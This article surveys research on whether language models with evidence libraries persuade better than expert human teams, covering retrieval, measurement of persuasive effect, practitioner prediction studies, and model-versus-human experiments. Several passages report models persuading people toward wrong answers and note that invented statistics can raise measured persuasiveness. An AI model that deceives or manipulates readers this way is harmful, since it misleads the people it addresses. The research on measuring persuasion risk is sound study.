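# Can language models with access to research evidence out-persuade teams of human experts?

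## The claim and how persuasion is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write an argument for almost any position in a few seconds. Since about 2022, researchers have run experiments to measure how much those arguments change people's minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed such experiments in politics, public health, marketing and charitable giving, and found that the models often matched human persuaders and sometimes did better.

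A more demanding claim is that a language model with access to scientific studies, survey data and trial results writes more persuasive arguments for a given position than a team of human experts. Trial results are the measured effects of earlier messages on randomly assigned audiences. An expert team is several people with professional skill in persuasion or in the subject who prepare an argument together.

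The claim rests on six premises, and any of them could fail while the others held:

- Language models already match skilled human persuaders.
- Factual content is a large part of what makes an argument persuade.
- Searching a library of documents gives a model better content than its memory does.
- Survey data and trial results improve the choice of which argument to make.
- An expert team with the same library does not catch up.
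- The advantage holds outside experiments, among people whom nobody is paying to read.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which language models out-persuaded championship debaters and professional canvassers in live text chats. But each of those opponents composed replies alone and on the spot, and a team that drafts and revises a text together may be harder to beat. A win for the model also wouldn't show why it won. The model might write so well that the research library adds nothing, in which case it would out-persuade the team, but not because of its access to evidence. Or the library might help both sides, but help the team more.

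### Language models and retrieval

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, describe large language models as machine learning models that learn patterns of language use, often from hundreds of billions of words. Given some text, a model computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions are good. The parameters also come to store a great deal of factual knowledge, because information about bus fares, for example, helps predict how a sentence about them ends. The text a user supplies is called the prompt.

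*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that because a model's parameters stay fixed after training, its stored knowledge may be incomplete, wrong or out of date. A model that lacks a fact often invents one, and even when its answer is right, it cannot point to the passage that supports it. This is a problem for persuasion because a model asked for the strongest statistic on a subject may produce a plausible number that no study reported.

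Retrieval gets around the problem by placing documents in the prompt at the moment of writing. Suppose a campaign wants the residents of a city to support free bus travel for people under 25, and it has an evidence library of a few thousand reports. Before anyone asks anything, software cuts the reports into passages and builds an index of them. (A cut in the wrong place can separate a finding from the sentence that limits it.) Then the work goes in five steps:

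1. The model writes a query, for example "free youth bus fares effect on employment".
2. A search program compares the query with the indexed passages. Some programs match exact words, which works well for names and rare terms but misses paraphrases. Others compare numerical representations of meaning, which catch the paraphrases. Many systems run both.
3. A second program re-orders the candidates and keeps the best few. The trimming matters because models make poorer use of evidence as the prompt gets longer.
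4. The system pastes the surviving passages into the prompt, next to the instruction to write an argument.
5. The model writes its answer in the usual way, by predicting what comes next, except that the passages now shape the prediction.

In simple systems, a designer fixes this sequence in advance, and a poor first query undermines every later step. In newer systems, which Tang and colleagues call agentic, the model's output determines whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. *Deep research* agents work this way. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) describes a loop in which the model issues a query, receives a selected set of documents, adds them to its working text, and repeats until it has enough for a long answer. Many of the underlying techniques are older than language models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)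 traces them to classical information retrieval, whose standard works go back to at least 1983.

Retrieval differs most from memory when the material could not have been in the training data, such as a client's files (Tang and colleagues' example) or the results of a company's private message tests. A model may well have learned famous published studies in training, in which case retrieving them adds little beyond a correct citation. Experimenters have to run the same model with and without the library to measure what retrieval adds. If the library helps less than expected, they cannot tell from the final text's score alone whether the search missed the evidence or the model ignored it.

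### Studies, surveys and trial results

The three kinds of evidence in the claim provide different information, as the bus campaign shows. A scientific study provides information about the world, such as what happened to employment or car traffic when another city cut its fares. A survey provides information about the audience, and might show that most residents think the scheme would cost three times its actual budget. A trial might send three leaflets to randomly chosen households and find that the one about cost raised support by 4 points and the one about the climate raised it by 1.

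None of these can replace the others. The study may show a large benefit that no resident cares about. The survey identifies a misconception, but correcting a misconception does not always persuade people. The trial shows which leaflet worked for those households in that month, but not whether its claims were true. A persuader with all three could in principle pick a concern that people have, answer it with accurate information, and check that choice against a message that has worked before. It is not yet known whether models do this better than professionals.

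Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that asking people what would change their minds, instead of running a trial, measures change badly. They trace the practice among pollsters back to 1954, when the Survey Research Center asked Americans whether Senator Joseph McCarthy's support would make them more or less likely to vote for a politician. When asked "does this make you more or less supportive?", people often report how supportive they are, not how much their support has changed. A resident who already likes free buses will answer "more supportive" to almost any fact about buses, including facts that changed nobody's mind.

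As an alternative, Graham and Coppock proposed asking people what their attitude would have been had they not known the information, and subtracting that from their current attitude. Neither form of question was perfect. They judged both against the difference in average attitudes between randomly assigned groups, which they could treat as an unbiased estimate of the information's effect. For the claim about models, this means that a library of polls without trials contains no direct measurement of persuasion, however many polls it holds.

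### The persuasive effect

A randomized experiment assigns participants to groups by chance. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from either the treatment or luck, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how much difference to expect from luck. One group, the control group, receives no persuasion, and in some experiments it reads nothing. In a propaganda experiment that Noels and colleagues describe, about 24% of people who read no article agreed with its thesis, compared with 47% of those who read a version by human propagandists. Without the control group, a reader might conclude that the propaganda persuaded nearly half its audience.

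Hackenburg and colleagues used a more closely matched control group. Its participants also chatted with a model, ChatGPT-4o, but about a non-political subject. Both groups therefore spent a similar amount of time typing to a partner, and the main difference was whether that partner tried to persuade them. Before and after the chat, every participant answered three questions about a policy position on scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers used the average of the three answers as the measure of that participant's attitude.

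The persuasive effect is the difference between the average final attitude of the treated group and that of the control group, adjusted for what participants thought beforehand. The adjustment is needed because random groups are never perfectly equal at the start. In its simplest form:

effect = (treated after − control after) − *b* × (treated before − control before)

Here *b* is how many points higher the final answer tends to be for each extra point in the starting answer. Researchers estimate it from the data, and it is a little below 1 when opinions are stable.

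The bus campaign can serve as an example again, with invented numbers. Three groups of 200 participants rate their support for free youth travel from 0 to 100. One group reads the model's text, another reads the expert team's text, and the control group reads a text about gardening.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 46 | 47 | +1 |
| Expert team | 45 | 53 | +8 |
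| Model | 48 | 58 | +10 |

In the final averages, the model's group is 11 points above the control group and the team's group is 6 points above it, so the model leads by 5 points. But the model's readers were more favorable to free buses before they read anything. With *b* at 0.8, the model's effect is 11 − 0.8 × 2 = 9.4 points and the team's is 6 − 0.8 × (−1) = 6.8 points, which reduces the lead to 2.6 points. Nearly half of the original lead came from chance differences in the groups' starting views. (Subtracting the control group's change from each of the others would give 9 and 7, which is the same as setting *b* to 1.) With groups of 200, a lead of 2.6 points could easily be due to chance too, which is one reason real experiments use thousands of participants.

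An effect of 9.4 points is an average movement along a scale, not the percentage of readers who changed sides. The same average could result from everyone shifting a little or from a quarter of the readers shifting by almost 40 points. On its own, the figure also doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Nearly all the experiments in the survey by Noels and colleagues measured the effect straight after the message, and few measured the same people again weeks later.

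Real analyses add further terms to the formula. Hackenburg and colleagues also accounted for the policy under discussion, the number of earlier conversations a participant had held, and differences among individual persuaders and among individual participants. The differences among persuaders are important here and easy to overlook. If one team writes one text, testing it on ten thousand readers gives a precise estimate of that text's effect but almost no information about expert teams in general, because the team may have performed worse than usual.

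Asking the same people twice can also distort the measured effect. Respondents might repeat their first answer to be consistent, which would hide some of the effect, or they might treat the second question as an invitation to revise, which would enlarge it. Two survey experiments in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* supported the second possibility. A control group that also answers twice removes any drift caused by repetition alone, but it would not correct for repetition making people more responsive to the message. Since readers of the model's text and of the team's text follow the same procedure, the comparison between them should be less distorted than the estimate of either text's effect.

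### Other yardsticks, and how they disagree

Controlled experiments are slow and expensive, and much of the literature uses measures that are easier to collect. The cheapest is to ask readers how convincing a text seems. Noels and colleagues class such ratings as proxies, because a reader can admire an argument without changing their mind.

Choosing the text that readers rate as more persuasive can mean choosing the one that changes their views less. In an invented example, three people read text A, rate its persuasiveness 9, 7 and 5 out of 10, and move 5, 3 and 1 points towards its position. Three others read text B, rate it 8, 6 and 4, and move 8, 6 and 4 points. For both texts, the readers who gave higher ratings also moved further, but A has the higher average rating (7 against 6) and only half the average effect (3 points against 6).

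Ratings also depend on who readers think the author is. In a study reviewed by Noels and colleagues, Karinshak and colleagues found that people rated vaccine messages from GPT-3, an early language model, above official ones from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The order reversed once the researchers revealed the sources. Böhm and colleagues found that disclosing AI authorship lowered readers' opinion of the author's competence but did not change their willingness to follow the advice.

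Debating contests measure persuasion by votes. In February 2019 Project Debater, an IBM machine built to argue aloud, faced the championship debater Harish Natarajan over whether to subsidise preschools. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the winner was the side that gained more votes. Natarajan won, with support for his side rising from 13% to 30% (Synced, 2019). But when asked which side had better enriched their knowledge, almost 60% of the audience chose the machine and 20% chose Natarajan. Noam Slonim, who co-led the project, said in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that the machine had scored higher on knowledge in almost all its debates with people.

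A vote of this kind comes closer to measuring persuasion than a rating does, because it records changes of opinion. But it is weak evidence of how persuasive either speaker was. Both addressed the same listeners, so the result cannot separate a strong case from a weak opponent, and a side that starts at 13% has a lot of room to gain. Fortune (2019) described the audience as journalists, software engineers and technology insiders at an IBM conference, so it did not represent the electorate.

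Researchers increasingly replace human readers with a second language model that acts as a judge or plays someone with an opinion. This allows thousands of tests in an afternoon, but it only works if the model responds as people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested this on an online discussion corpus in which the original posters confirm whether a reply changed their view. People and models agreed on the strongest cues but differed on subtler ones. People responded more to novel content and assertive language, while the models favoured tidy formatting and closeness to the topic. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signals of credibility. A model judge would therefore probably overrate the citation-heavy text that retrieval tends to produce.

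Automated tests do not agree with one another either. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Among the five most capable models, which matter most to the claim, the average agreement was zero, so their order depended largely on the choice of test.

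Part of the disagreement came from refusals. One test asked the models to argue for factually false statements, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the statement in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs in which it had argued as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for the models. Its low score therefore reflected unwillingness to argue for the statements, even though its ability to do so was high. Refusals could also lower a model's score in a contest with human experts if it is assigned a position it tends to decline or soften.

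For many campaigns, what people do matters most. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had models talk to British adults about real petitions, then measured both support for the petition and signatures, which required a name and an email address. In their second experiment, the models followed one of eight strategies. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support but the worst of the eight for producing signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 percentage points over the control group, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the techniques. In the first experiment, the effects on support and signing had a correlation of 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type.

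Eight strategies and fifteen combinations are few points from which to estimate a correlation, and the strategies did not differ much on signatures, so the finding does not prove that attitudes and actions are unrelated. It does cast doubt on the claim, because a library of studies supplies information, which raised support but did least for signatures. A model with the library could beat a team on a 0 to 100 scale but persuade fewer people to act. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model also outdid professional canvassers at raising real donations. That model was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, so more practical facts may still lead people to act.

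### Persuading, informing and deceiving

Jones and Bergen define persuasion as any influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could, in principle, resist. This includes both rational persuasion, which appeals openly to reason and evidence, and manipulation, which works covertly through weaknesses in how people decide. They define deception as manipulation that creates false beliefs, whether or not it is intended, because philosophers dispute whether a language model can have intentions. A statistic that a model makes up by accident therefore counts as deception if it sways readers who believe it.

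Informing people is different from persuading them. Someone can learn a true fact and keep the same opinion, as many in Project Debater's audience seem to have done, or change their opinion without learning anything true.

The persuasive effect does not reflect any of these distinctions. Suppose one text contains ten sound statistics and moves readers by 6 points, while another contains the same ten plus ten invented ones and moves them by 8. The second text scores higher. Such a case is plausible, because when Hackenburg and colleagues compared the conditions in their experiments, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was also almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

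A fair test of the claim has to measure accuracy as well as persuasive effect, for both the model and the human team, since professional persuaders may also use inaccurate numbers that suit their case. Fact-checking each sentence will not catch the selective use of facts, which Jones and Bergen give as an example of why there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. An evidence library makes that kind of selection easy. For example, a persuader can search for studies that favour free buses, and an argument built from the results can be accurate in every sentence and still give a false picture of the research.

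## What expert human teams know about persuading

Few people have all the skills that a persuasive argument requires. They have to find the evidence, write clearly, and know what the audience already believes and cares about. In a conversation, they also have to answer objections as they come up.

Scientists who study a subject know the research, including which findings later studies failed to confirm, but most rarely write for people with no interest in their field. Advertising writers are good at holding those people's attention, but may know little about a subject until a client hires them. Campaign consultants study the audience through polls and focus groups (small moderated discussions with voters) and decide which issues a campaign should raise. Competitive debaters train to find evidence quickly and use it against an opponent. Canvassers, who approach strangers to ask for a vote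 or a donation, hold thousands of short conversations and see at once how each person reacts.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested models against accomplished debaters and experienced canvassers. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they spent an average of eight paid hours researching the issues. The 19 canvassers who argued about policy had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. But the experts could make little use of prepared material, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text. A debater with a good answer ready had to retype it. The debaters each held about five practice conversations, but nobody told them how much they had changed their partners' views.

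The debaters and canvassers also worked alone, whereas an expert team can revise a shared argument before any participant reads it.

### How a team prepares an argument

In the bus campaign, a scientist on the team might collect studies of cities that cut fares, while a pollster finds that residents overestimate the cost. Three writers each draft a leaflet, one about the cost, one about jobs and one about fairness to young people. The others criticise the drafts. The scientist strikes out a claim about jobs that rests on one small study, and a consultant points out that pensioners will ask why they still have to pay. The team revises the leaflets, shows them to randomly chosen groups of residents, and prints the one that persuades them most.

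An expert working alone typically writes one or two drafts, has nobody to catch mistakes, and often can't find out whether a different approach would have worked better. But in a team, a senior member can talk the others out of a good idea, and a text that has to satisfy everyone may lose whatever made it striking. A team can discover such mistakes by testing its drafts, but only if the better version is among those tested.

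Many real teams replace the trial with a simpler method. *Development and testing of relative risk-based health messages for electronic cigarette products* describes how researchers narrowed down 26 draft messages. Eight experts, drawn from a group that included academics, health psychologists, policy advisers and experienced vapers, rated every message for accuracy, persuasiveness and clarity. They also named three messages to recommend and three to abandon. The researchers excluded the messages that experts had advised abandoning and showed the eight highest-scoring of the rest to members of the public, who rated how understandable, convincing and believable they were. Neither stage measured whether the messages changed people's views.

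### How well practitioners predict

A team that doesn't test its drafts has to predict which one will work. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured how well people who work in politics predict this. They gathered 172 short texts that campaigners had used to support or oppose 21 policies, including legalising marijuana, cancelling student debt and increasing border security. The texts came from sources such as advocacy groups' voter guides and prominent politicians' social media accounts, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). One, from the Marijuana Policy Project, cited a Gallup poll in which 66% of Americans supported legalisation.

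To measure the messages' effects, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people either to read messages on three issues or to join a control group that read none, then asked for their opinions. This produced 67,215 observations. Next, 1,524 practitioners from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations made 22,763 predictions about the messages' effects, about 15 each. Of these practitioners, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. For comparison, 21,247 laypeople made 63,442 predictions.

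Practitioners and laypeople both predicted the messages' effects barely better than chance. The laypeople greatly overestimated the messages' influence, and once Broockman and colleagues accounted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the laypeople's. The result held for highly experienced practitioners and for those who called themselves experts on the issue.

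To see why the adjustment matters, suppose leaflets A, B and C raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points. A consultant predicts 3, 1 and 2, while a layperson predicts 13, 11 and 12. The consultant's numbers are much closer to the truth, but both people rank the leaflets in the same wrong order and would print A, the weakest. Knowing roughly how little most messages achieve helps a team plan a budget, but it doesn't help them choose between drafts.

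Some of the failure was unavoidable because the measured differences between messages were partly due to chance, which no forecaster can predict. The 67,215 observations were spread over 172 messages and a control group, leaving fewer than 400 per message. This noise lowers everyone's score and makes any real gap between professionals and the public look smaller, although it would be unlikely to hide a large one.

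A campaign that loses an election does not learn which leaflet failed, but many of these practitioners also had access to test results, so lack of feedback may not explain their poor showing. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, a blog post from a company that helps campaigns test messages, reports that 53% of those in the study said they often used rigorous testing. Broockman and colleagues found that differences in practitioners' experience and in the information around them did not meaningfully explain who predicted well.

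Experts did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, practitioners of behavioural science and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Republicans' and Democrats' attitudes and behaviour towards masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople. But all three groups overestimated the effects, so the experts may have been more accurate partly because they expected smaller effects, as was the case in the political study. Seven messages on one subject are also a much narrower test than 172 messages on 21 subjects.

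### What campaigns' own experiments found

Practitioners might predict poorly because all competent messages have nearly the same effect, in which case choosing well would hardly matter. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) checks this using 146 experiments that American campaigns had run for their own use. The experiments covered 617 video advertisements from 51 campaigns in the 2018 and 2020 elections, and more than 500,000 respondents. The archive contains every eligible experiment run on Swayable, a commercial testing platform, so the campaigns could not hide tests that had gone badly.

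In each experiment, respondents watched either a campaign's advertisement or an unrelated public service video, such as one about texting while driving. They then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidates and how favourably they saw them. The researchers converted these ratings to scales from 0 to 100. They estimated how much the advertisements' true effects varied after removing the variation expected from chance alone. The last column of the table gives the range that would contain about two thirds of the advertisements' effects if those effects followed a bell curve.

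| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects | Range for about two thirds of ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 to 3.7 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| 2020, presidency | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.2 |

These effects are small, and the researchers expected them to be even smaller outside a survey. But across elections and outcomes, their standard deviation was about half the average effect, so advertisements 50% better or worse than average were common. Choosing better advertisements could therefore help a campaign, and Hewitt and colleagues calculated that a typical Senate campaign should spend at least a tenth of its media budget on testing.

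They also tested whether theories of persuasion could be used to identify the better advertisements. They drew on academic research and practitioners' ideas to list features that might matter, such as a negative tone, an appeal to anger or enthusiasm, an ordinary person as the speaker, new facts, or high production values. Research assistants coded each advertisement for these features, and the researchers compared the codes with the measured effects.

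Almost no pattern held from one kind of election to another. There was one consistent pattern in 39 opportunities to find one. In both sets of 2020 races, pushier advertisements did more to improve opinions of the candidate, but this pattern did not hold for vote choice. Features that predicted success in 2018 did not predict it in similar races in 2020. Together, all the main theories explained between none and about a third of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election.

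New facts were among the features that did not consistently predict success. This is only weak evidence against the premise that factual content is a large part of persuasion, because a short video about a candidate has room for far fewer facts than a written argument or a long chat.

The coding was also unreliable for some features, which could hide a real pattern. Assistants agreed closely on the sex and race of the main speaker but poorly on how pushy an advertisement was. Hewitt and colleagues found similar results for the features coded reliably, so coding errors are unlikely to explain the whole result. All the advertisements supported Democrats or opposed Republicans, so the archive cannot show whether Republican campaigns would have found more consistent rules.

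### Why poor predictors may still write well

Professional persuaders may have real skill that these two studies could not detect, so the results don't show that a model should beat them easily. The practitioners were comparing messages that campaigners had already chosen to publish, and the advertisements in the archive had all reached production, so the worst ideas had probably been dropped already. A consultant may know at once that a leaflet insulting drivers will lose votes for free buses, but have no idea which of two decent leaflets will win more.

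Skill can also improve everything a person writes without helping them rank their own work. A songwriter whose songs are all better than an amateur's may still guess wrong about which one will be a hit.

Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence that people differ in their ability to persuade. In their experiments, elite debaters moved participants by 8.3 points relative to the control group, compared with 4.7 points for randomly recruited laypeople. The debaters had weeks of notice, paid research time and larger bonuses, and the laypeople had none of these, so talent and training may account for only part of the gap. But professional teams also have time to prepare, so it makes sense to count the effect of preparation as part of the experts' advantage.

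The same experiments included laypeople selected by performance. In a four-round tournament, 1,154 online workers tried to persuade real participants, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to continue. This group achieved 7.2 points, not far behind the debaters. Selecting people by measured performance therefore found good persuaders among those without credentials. Individuals within each group differed little, however, with an estimated standard deviation of only 0.7 points. A team would gain very little by handing the work to its best debater, so its advantage would have to come from combining skills, revising and testing.

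*Crowdsourcing effective educational interventions* (Priniski and Horne, 2019) also suggests that selecting written arguments that have worked before can make up for their writers' lack of credentials. The researchers compared arguments that had changed at least one user's mind on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, with material that academics had published on the same eight topics. In two experiments that analyzed data from 1,561 participants, the forum arguments worked better against racist and anti-immigrant beliefs, the academic material worked better on climate change, and the other five comparisons showed no clear difference.

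There was only one argument from each source per topic, so this result is weak evidence about academics or Reddit users in general. The academics were subject experts and may not have included a writer or campaign consultant. Still, it is a poor result for a team that relies on subject knowledge alone.

The prediction studies undermine the idea that experience can replace testing. An experienced team that picks its final draft by instinct is choosing almost at random among its competent drafts, and a model that could predict effects even moderately well would have an advantage over it. A team that runs a trial doesn't need to predict well, as long as it produces several good and sufficiently different drafts.

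### Whether groups judge better than individuals

Teams that cannot run a trial may still improve their choices by pooling their members' judgments. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard online workers would try at a simple task under 15 conditions. Some conditions changed the pay, and others used psychological motivators, such as comparison with other workers. The instructions differed between conditions by essentially one paragraph.

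The average of all the forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, and averaging just five experts already brought a large improvement. Averaging also improved the ranking of the conditions, a task closer to what a team does when it chooses a draft. An individual's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking, while the ranking from a whole group's average reached about 0.8.

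Professors with more citations, a higher rank or publications on the topic predicted no more accurately than other professors. Undergraduates, business students and online workers ranked the conditions as well as the academics did, but were worse at predicting the size of the effects. This suggests that a team would gain more from five separate opinions than from one eminent adviser.

Averaging forecasts may help less with political messages. It cancels errors that differ from person to person, such as one forecaster's overconfidence about humour and another's about statistics, but not errors that everyone shares. If a whole profession wrongly believes that attacks work better than praise, the average will be wrong too. DellaVigna and Pope also averaged forecasts that people had made separately, whereas team members talk to each other and can easily adopt each other's mistakes. A team would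 do better to collect written predictions before it meets.

None of this directly compares how persuasive a team's text is with how persuasive its members' texts are when they write alone. The case for treating teams as stronger opponents rests on how they work, the value of averaging, and their opportunity to test. That case is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that every team is better than its best member.

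### Three opponents for a model

"A team of human experts" could mean three quite different opponents, and a model might beat one of them and lose to another.

| Opponent | What the team may use | What a win for the model would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Team without AI | Its own knowledge and ordinary research | A client would get a more persuasive argument from the model with its library than from a conventional team |
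| Team with the same evidence library | Everything above, plus the model's studies, surveys and trial results | The model's lead does not come from having evidence that the team lacked |
| Team that itself uses a model | The library and a comparable model for searching, drafting or criticism | The professionals' work adds less than the model achieves without them |

Of these opponents, a team without AI is the easiest to find in existing research, because studies can use television advertisements that such teams have already made. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that language models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Professionals make such advertisements, but they did not make these to compete with a model. A win over a team without AI also doesn't show whether the model wrote better or just had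 better material.

Giving the team the same evidence library removes the second possibility, and the claim's fifth premise is about a team with that access. But equal access is hard to arrange. Suppose the bus library holds 3,000 reports and a person needs 20 minutes to read one. Reading them all would take 1,000 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for a team of five. With a two-day deadline, the team could read only a small fraction of them. The experimenters also need to give both sides the same opportunity to test drafts, since a trial could help either side more than another hundred studies.

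A team that uses a model is the most realistic opponent. Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content*, a report by an investor in political technology, lists drafting and editing content among the top emerging uses of AI in American politics. Such a team can still lose to a model working alone. It could submit the model's text unchanged, but people edit, and their edits can make a text worse.

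*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* compared advertising and campaign texts produced by professional content creators from a large consulting firm and by ChatGPT-4, working separately and in combination. Readers rated the texts more highly when the model worked alone or produced the final version from a human draft than when the professionals worked alone or produced the final version from the model's draft. The study measured perceived quality, so it doesn't show which texts changed more minds, and the professionals had a much weaker model than a team would have today. A team might gain more by leaving the model's sentences alone and spending its time checking the facts, deciding which concern to address, and testing several versions.

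## Direct comparisons between models and skilled human persuaders

Researchers have mostly tested models against people working without AI, almost always one person at a time. Since 2022, both the models and their human opponents have become stronger, with the opponents ranging from paid online workers in early studies to political consultants and champion debaters in later ones. Models tied with humans at the start of this period and clearly beat them by the end. The format also changed from short written messages to live conversation, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

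### Written messages

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 against ordinary people in the last weeks of 2022. For a proposal to ban smoking in public places, the researchers collected 50 messages from GPT-3 and 50 from online workers who already supported the ban. GPT-3 and the workers received the same request for about 200 words, and the workers competed for a $100 prize for the most persuasive message. Other participants each read one of these messages, while a control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

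GPT-3's messages raised support for the ban by 3.6 points, and the workers' messages raised it by 3.4. In a second experiment, on banning assault weapons, the model's messages raised support by 1.8 points and the workers' by 2.4. Either difference could easily be due to chance, so the models were about as persuasive as motivated amateurs.

Bai and colleagues also had people read five of the model's messages and pick the one they expected to work best. Across the two experiments, picking added 0.9 points to the effect of the model's messages, a gain just short of statistical significance. This modest gain fits the finding by Broockman and colleagues that people are bad at predicting the effects of messages.

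About 94% of people who read the model's messages thought a human had written them. Readers considered the writer better informed, more logical and less angry when the message came from the model, and more original and more inclined to tell stories when it came from a worker.

The workers were amateurs, and Bai and colleagues pointed out that professionals might do better. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested professionals against GPT-4 in late 2023. They recruited eight people who had worked on message strategy at American political consulting firms and asked for messages of under 200 words on vaccine mandates, deportations, and whether American elections are rigged. They kept recruiting until they had three messages for each side of each issue, 18 in all. GPT-4 received nearly the same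 instruction, with a target of 187 words, the average length of the consultants' messages.

The 4,955 participants were about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each read three messages, one per issue, except for a control group that read none. The researchers also had GPT-4 write in the role of a committed Democrat or Republican, but on average these messages were not clearly more persuasive than its ordinary ones.

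GPT-4's ordinary messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for the statements and by 2.4 when arguing against them. Nearly all of that lead came from positions associated with the American right:

| Position argued | GPT-4's lead over the consultants (points) |
|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 4.1 |
| Deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration | 3.4 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response to pandemics | 6.3 |
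| Elections are not rigged | 0.9 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.5 |

The first three leads average 4.6 points. The last three average 0.8, and none is distinguishable from zero. All eight consultants were Democrats, so they probably disagreed with the positions on which they lost and agreed with those on which they tied. The researchers checked whether the consultants had put less effort into the right-wing messages and found that these were about as long as the others. But length is a poor measure of effort, since a 180-word message can still miss the best argument for its position.

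The tie is more relevant to the claim than the loss, because a campaign would normally hire consultants from its own side. But the tie is estimated from only three messages per position, so one weak message makes up a third of the consultants' score.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggested two reasons why the consultants may have performed below their usual standard. They may be more used to writing slogans, full speeches or debate replies than messages of 8 to 12 sentences. They may also normally write in groups and spend weeks or months on a piece. The experiment therefore tested experts' writing largely without the benefits of working as a team.

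Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched five databases up to May 2025 and found seven studies that met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between models and people. They included the lay-writer study but not the consultant study. A meta-analysis averages the results of separate studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Because these studies used different scales, the researchers converted each difference between models and people into standard deviations, which measure how widely participants' answers spread.

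On average, the models led by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, this would be a lead of half a point, with an interval from about 1 point behind to about 2 points ahead.

An average near zero more likely means that models win in some settings and people in others than that they are equally persuasive everywhere, because about three quarters of the variation among the 12 results was more than chance would produce. It is harder to tell which settings favour the models. The model, the format and the subject each had no significant influence when considered separately. In an analysis of all three together, models did better in conversation than in single messages, by 0.49 standard deviations. But the same analysis ranked the GPT-3 family above the GPT-4 family, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues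 warn that with so few studies, the analysis may be fitting chance patterns in the data.

The meta-analysis also combined very different comparisons. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the human texts included work by amateurs, a public health agency and propagandists. Two of the 12 comparisons measured only how effective readers thought a message was. The combined result is a fair summary of the early research, but it gives little indication of how a 2026 model would perform against experts.

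### Live conversation and debate

The most obvious objection to the early studies was that their human writers had little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this with financial incentives in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their first experiment had 1,242 people, of whom 354 acted as persuaders and the rest took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer, and quiz takers earned money for being correct.

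Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was assigned to argue for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude led by 3.5 percentage points when arguing for the right answer (88.6% against 85.1%) and by 10.3 points when arguing for the wrong one (45.7% against 35.4%). These percentages include people who would have chosen the answer anyway, so only the differences between Claude and the humans reflect persuasion. The lead may be smaller for right answers because quiz takers chose them so often that there was little room to do better.

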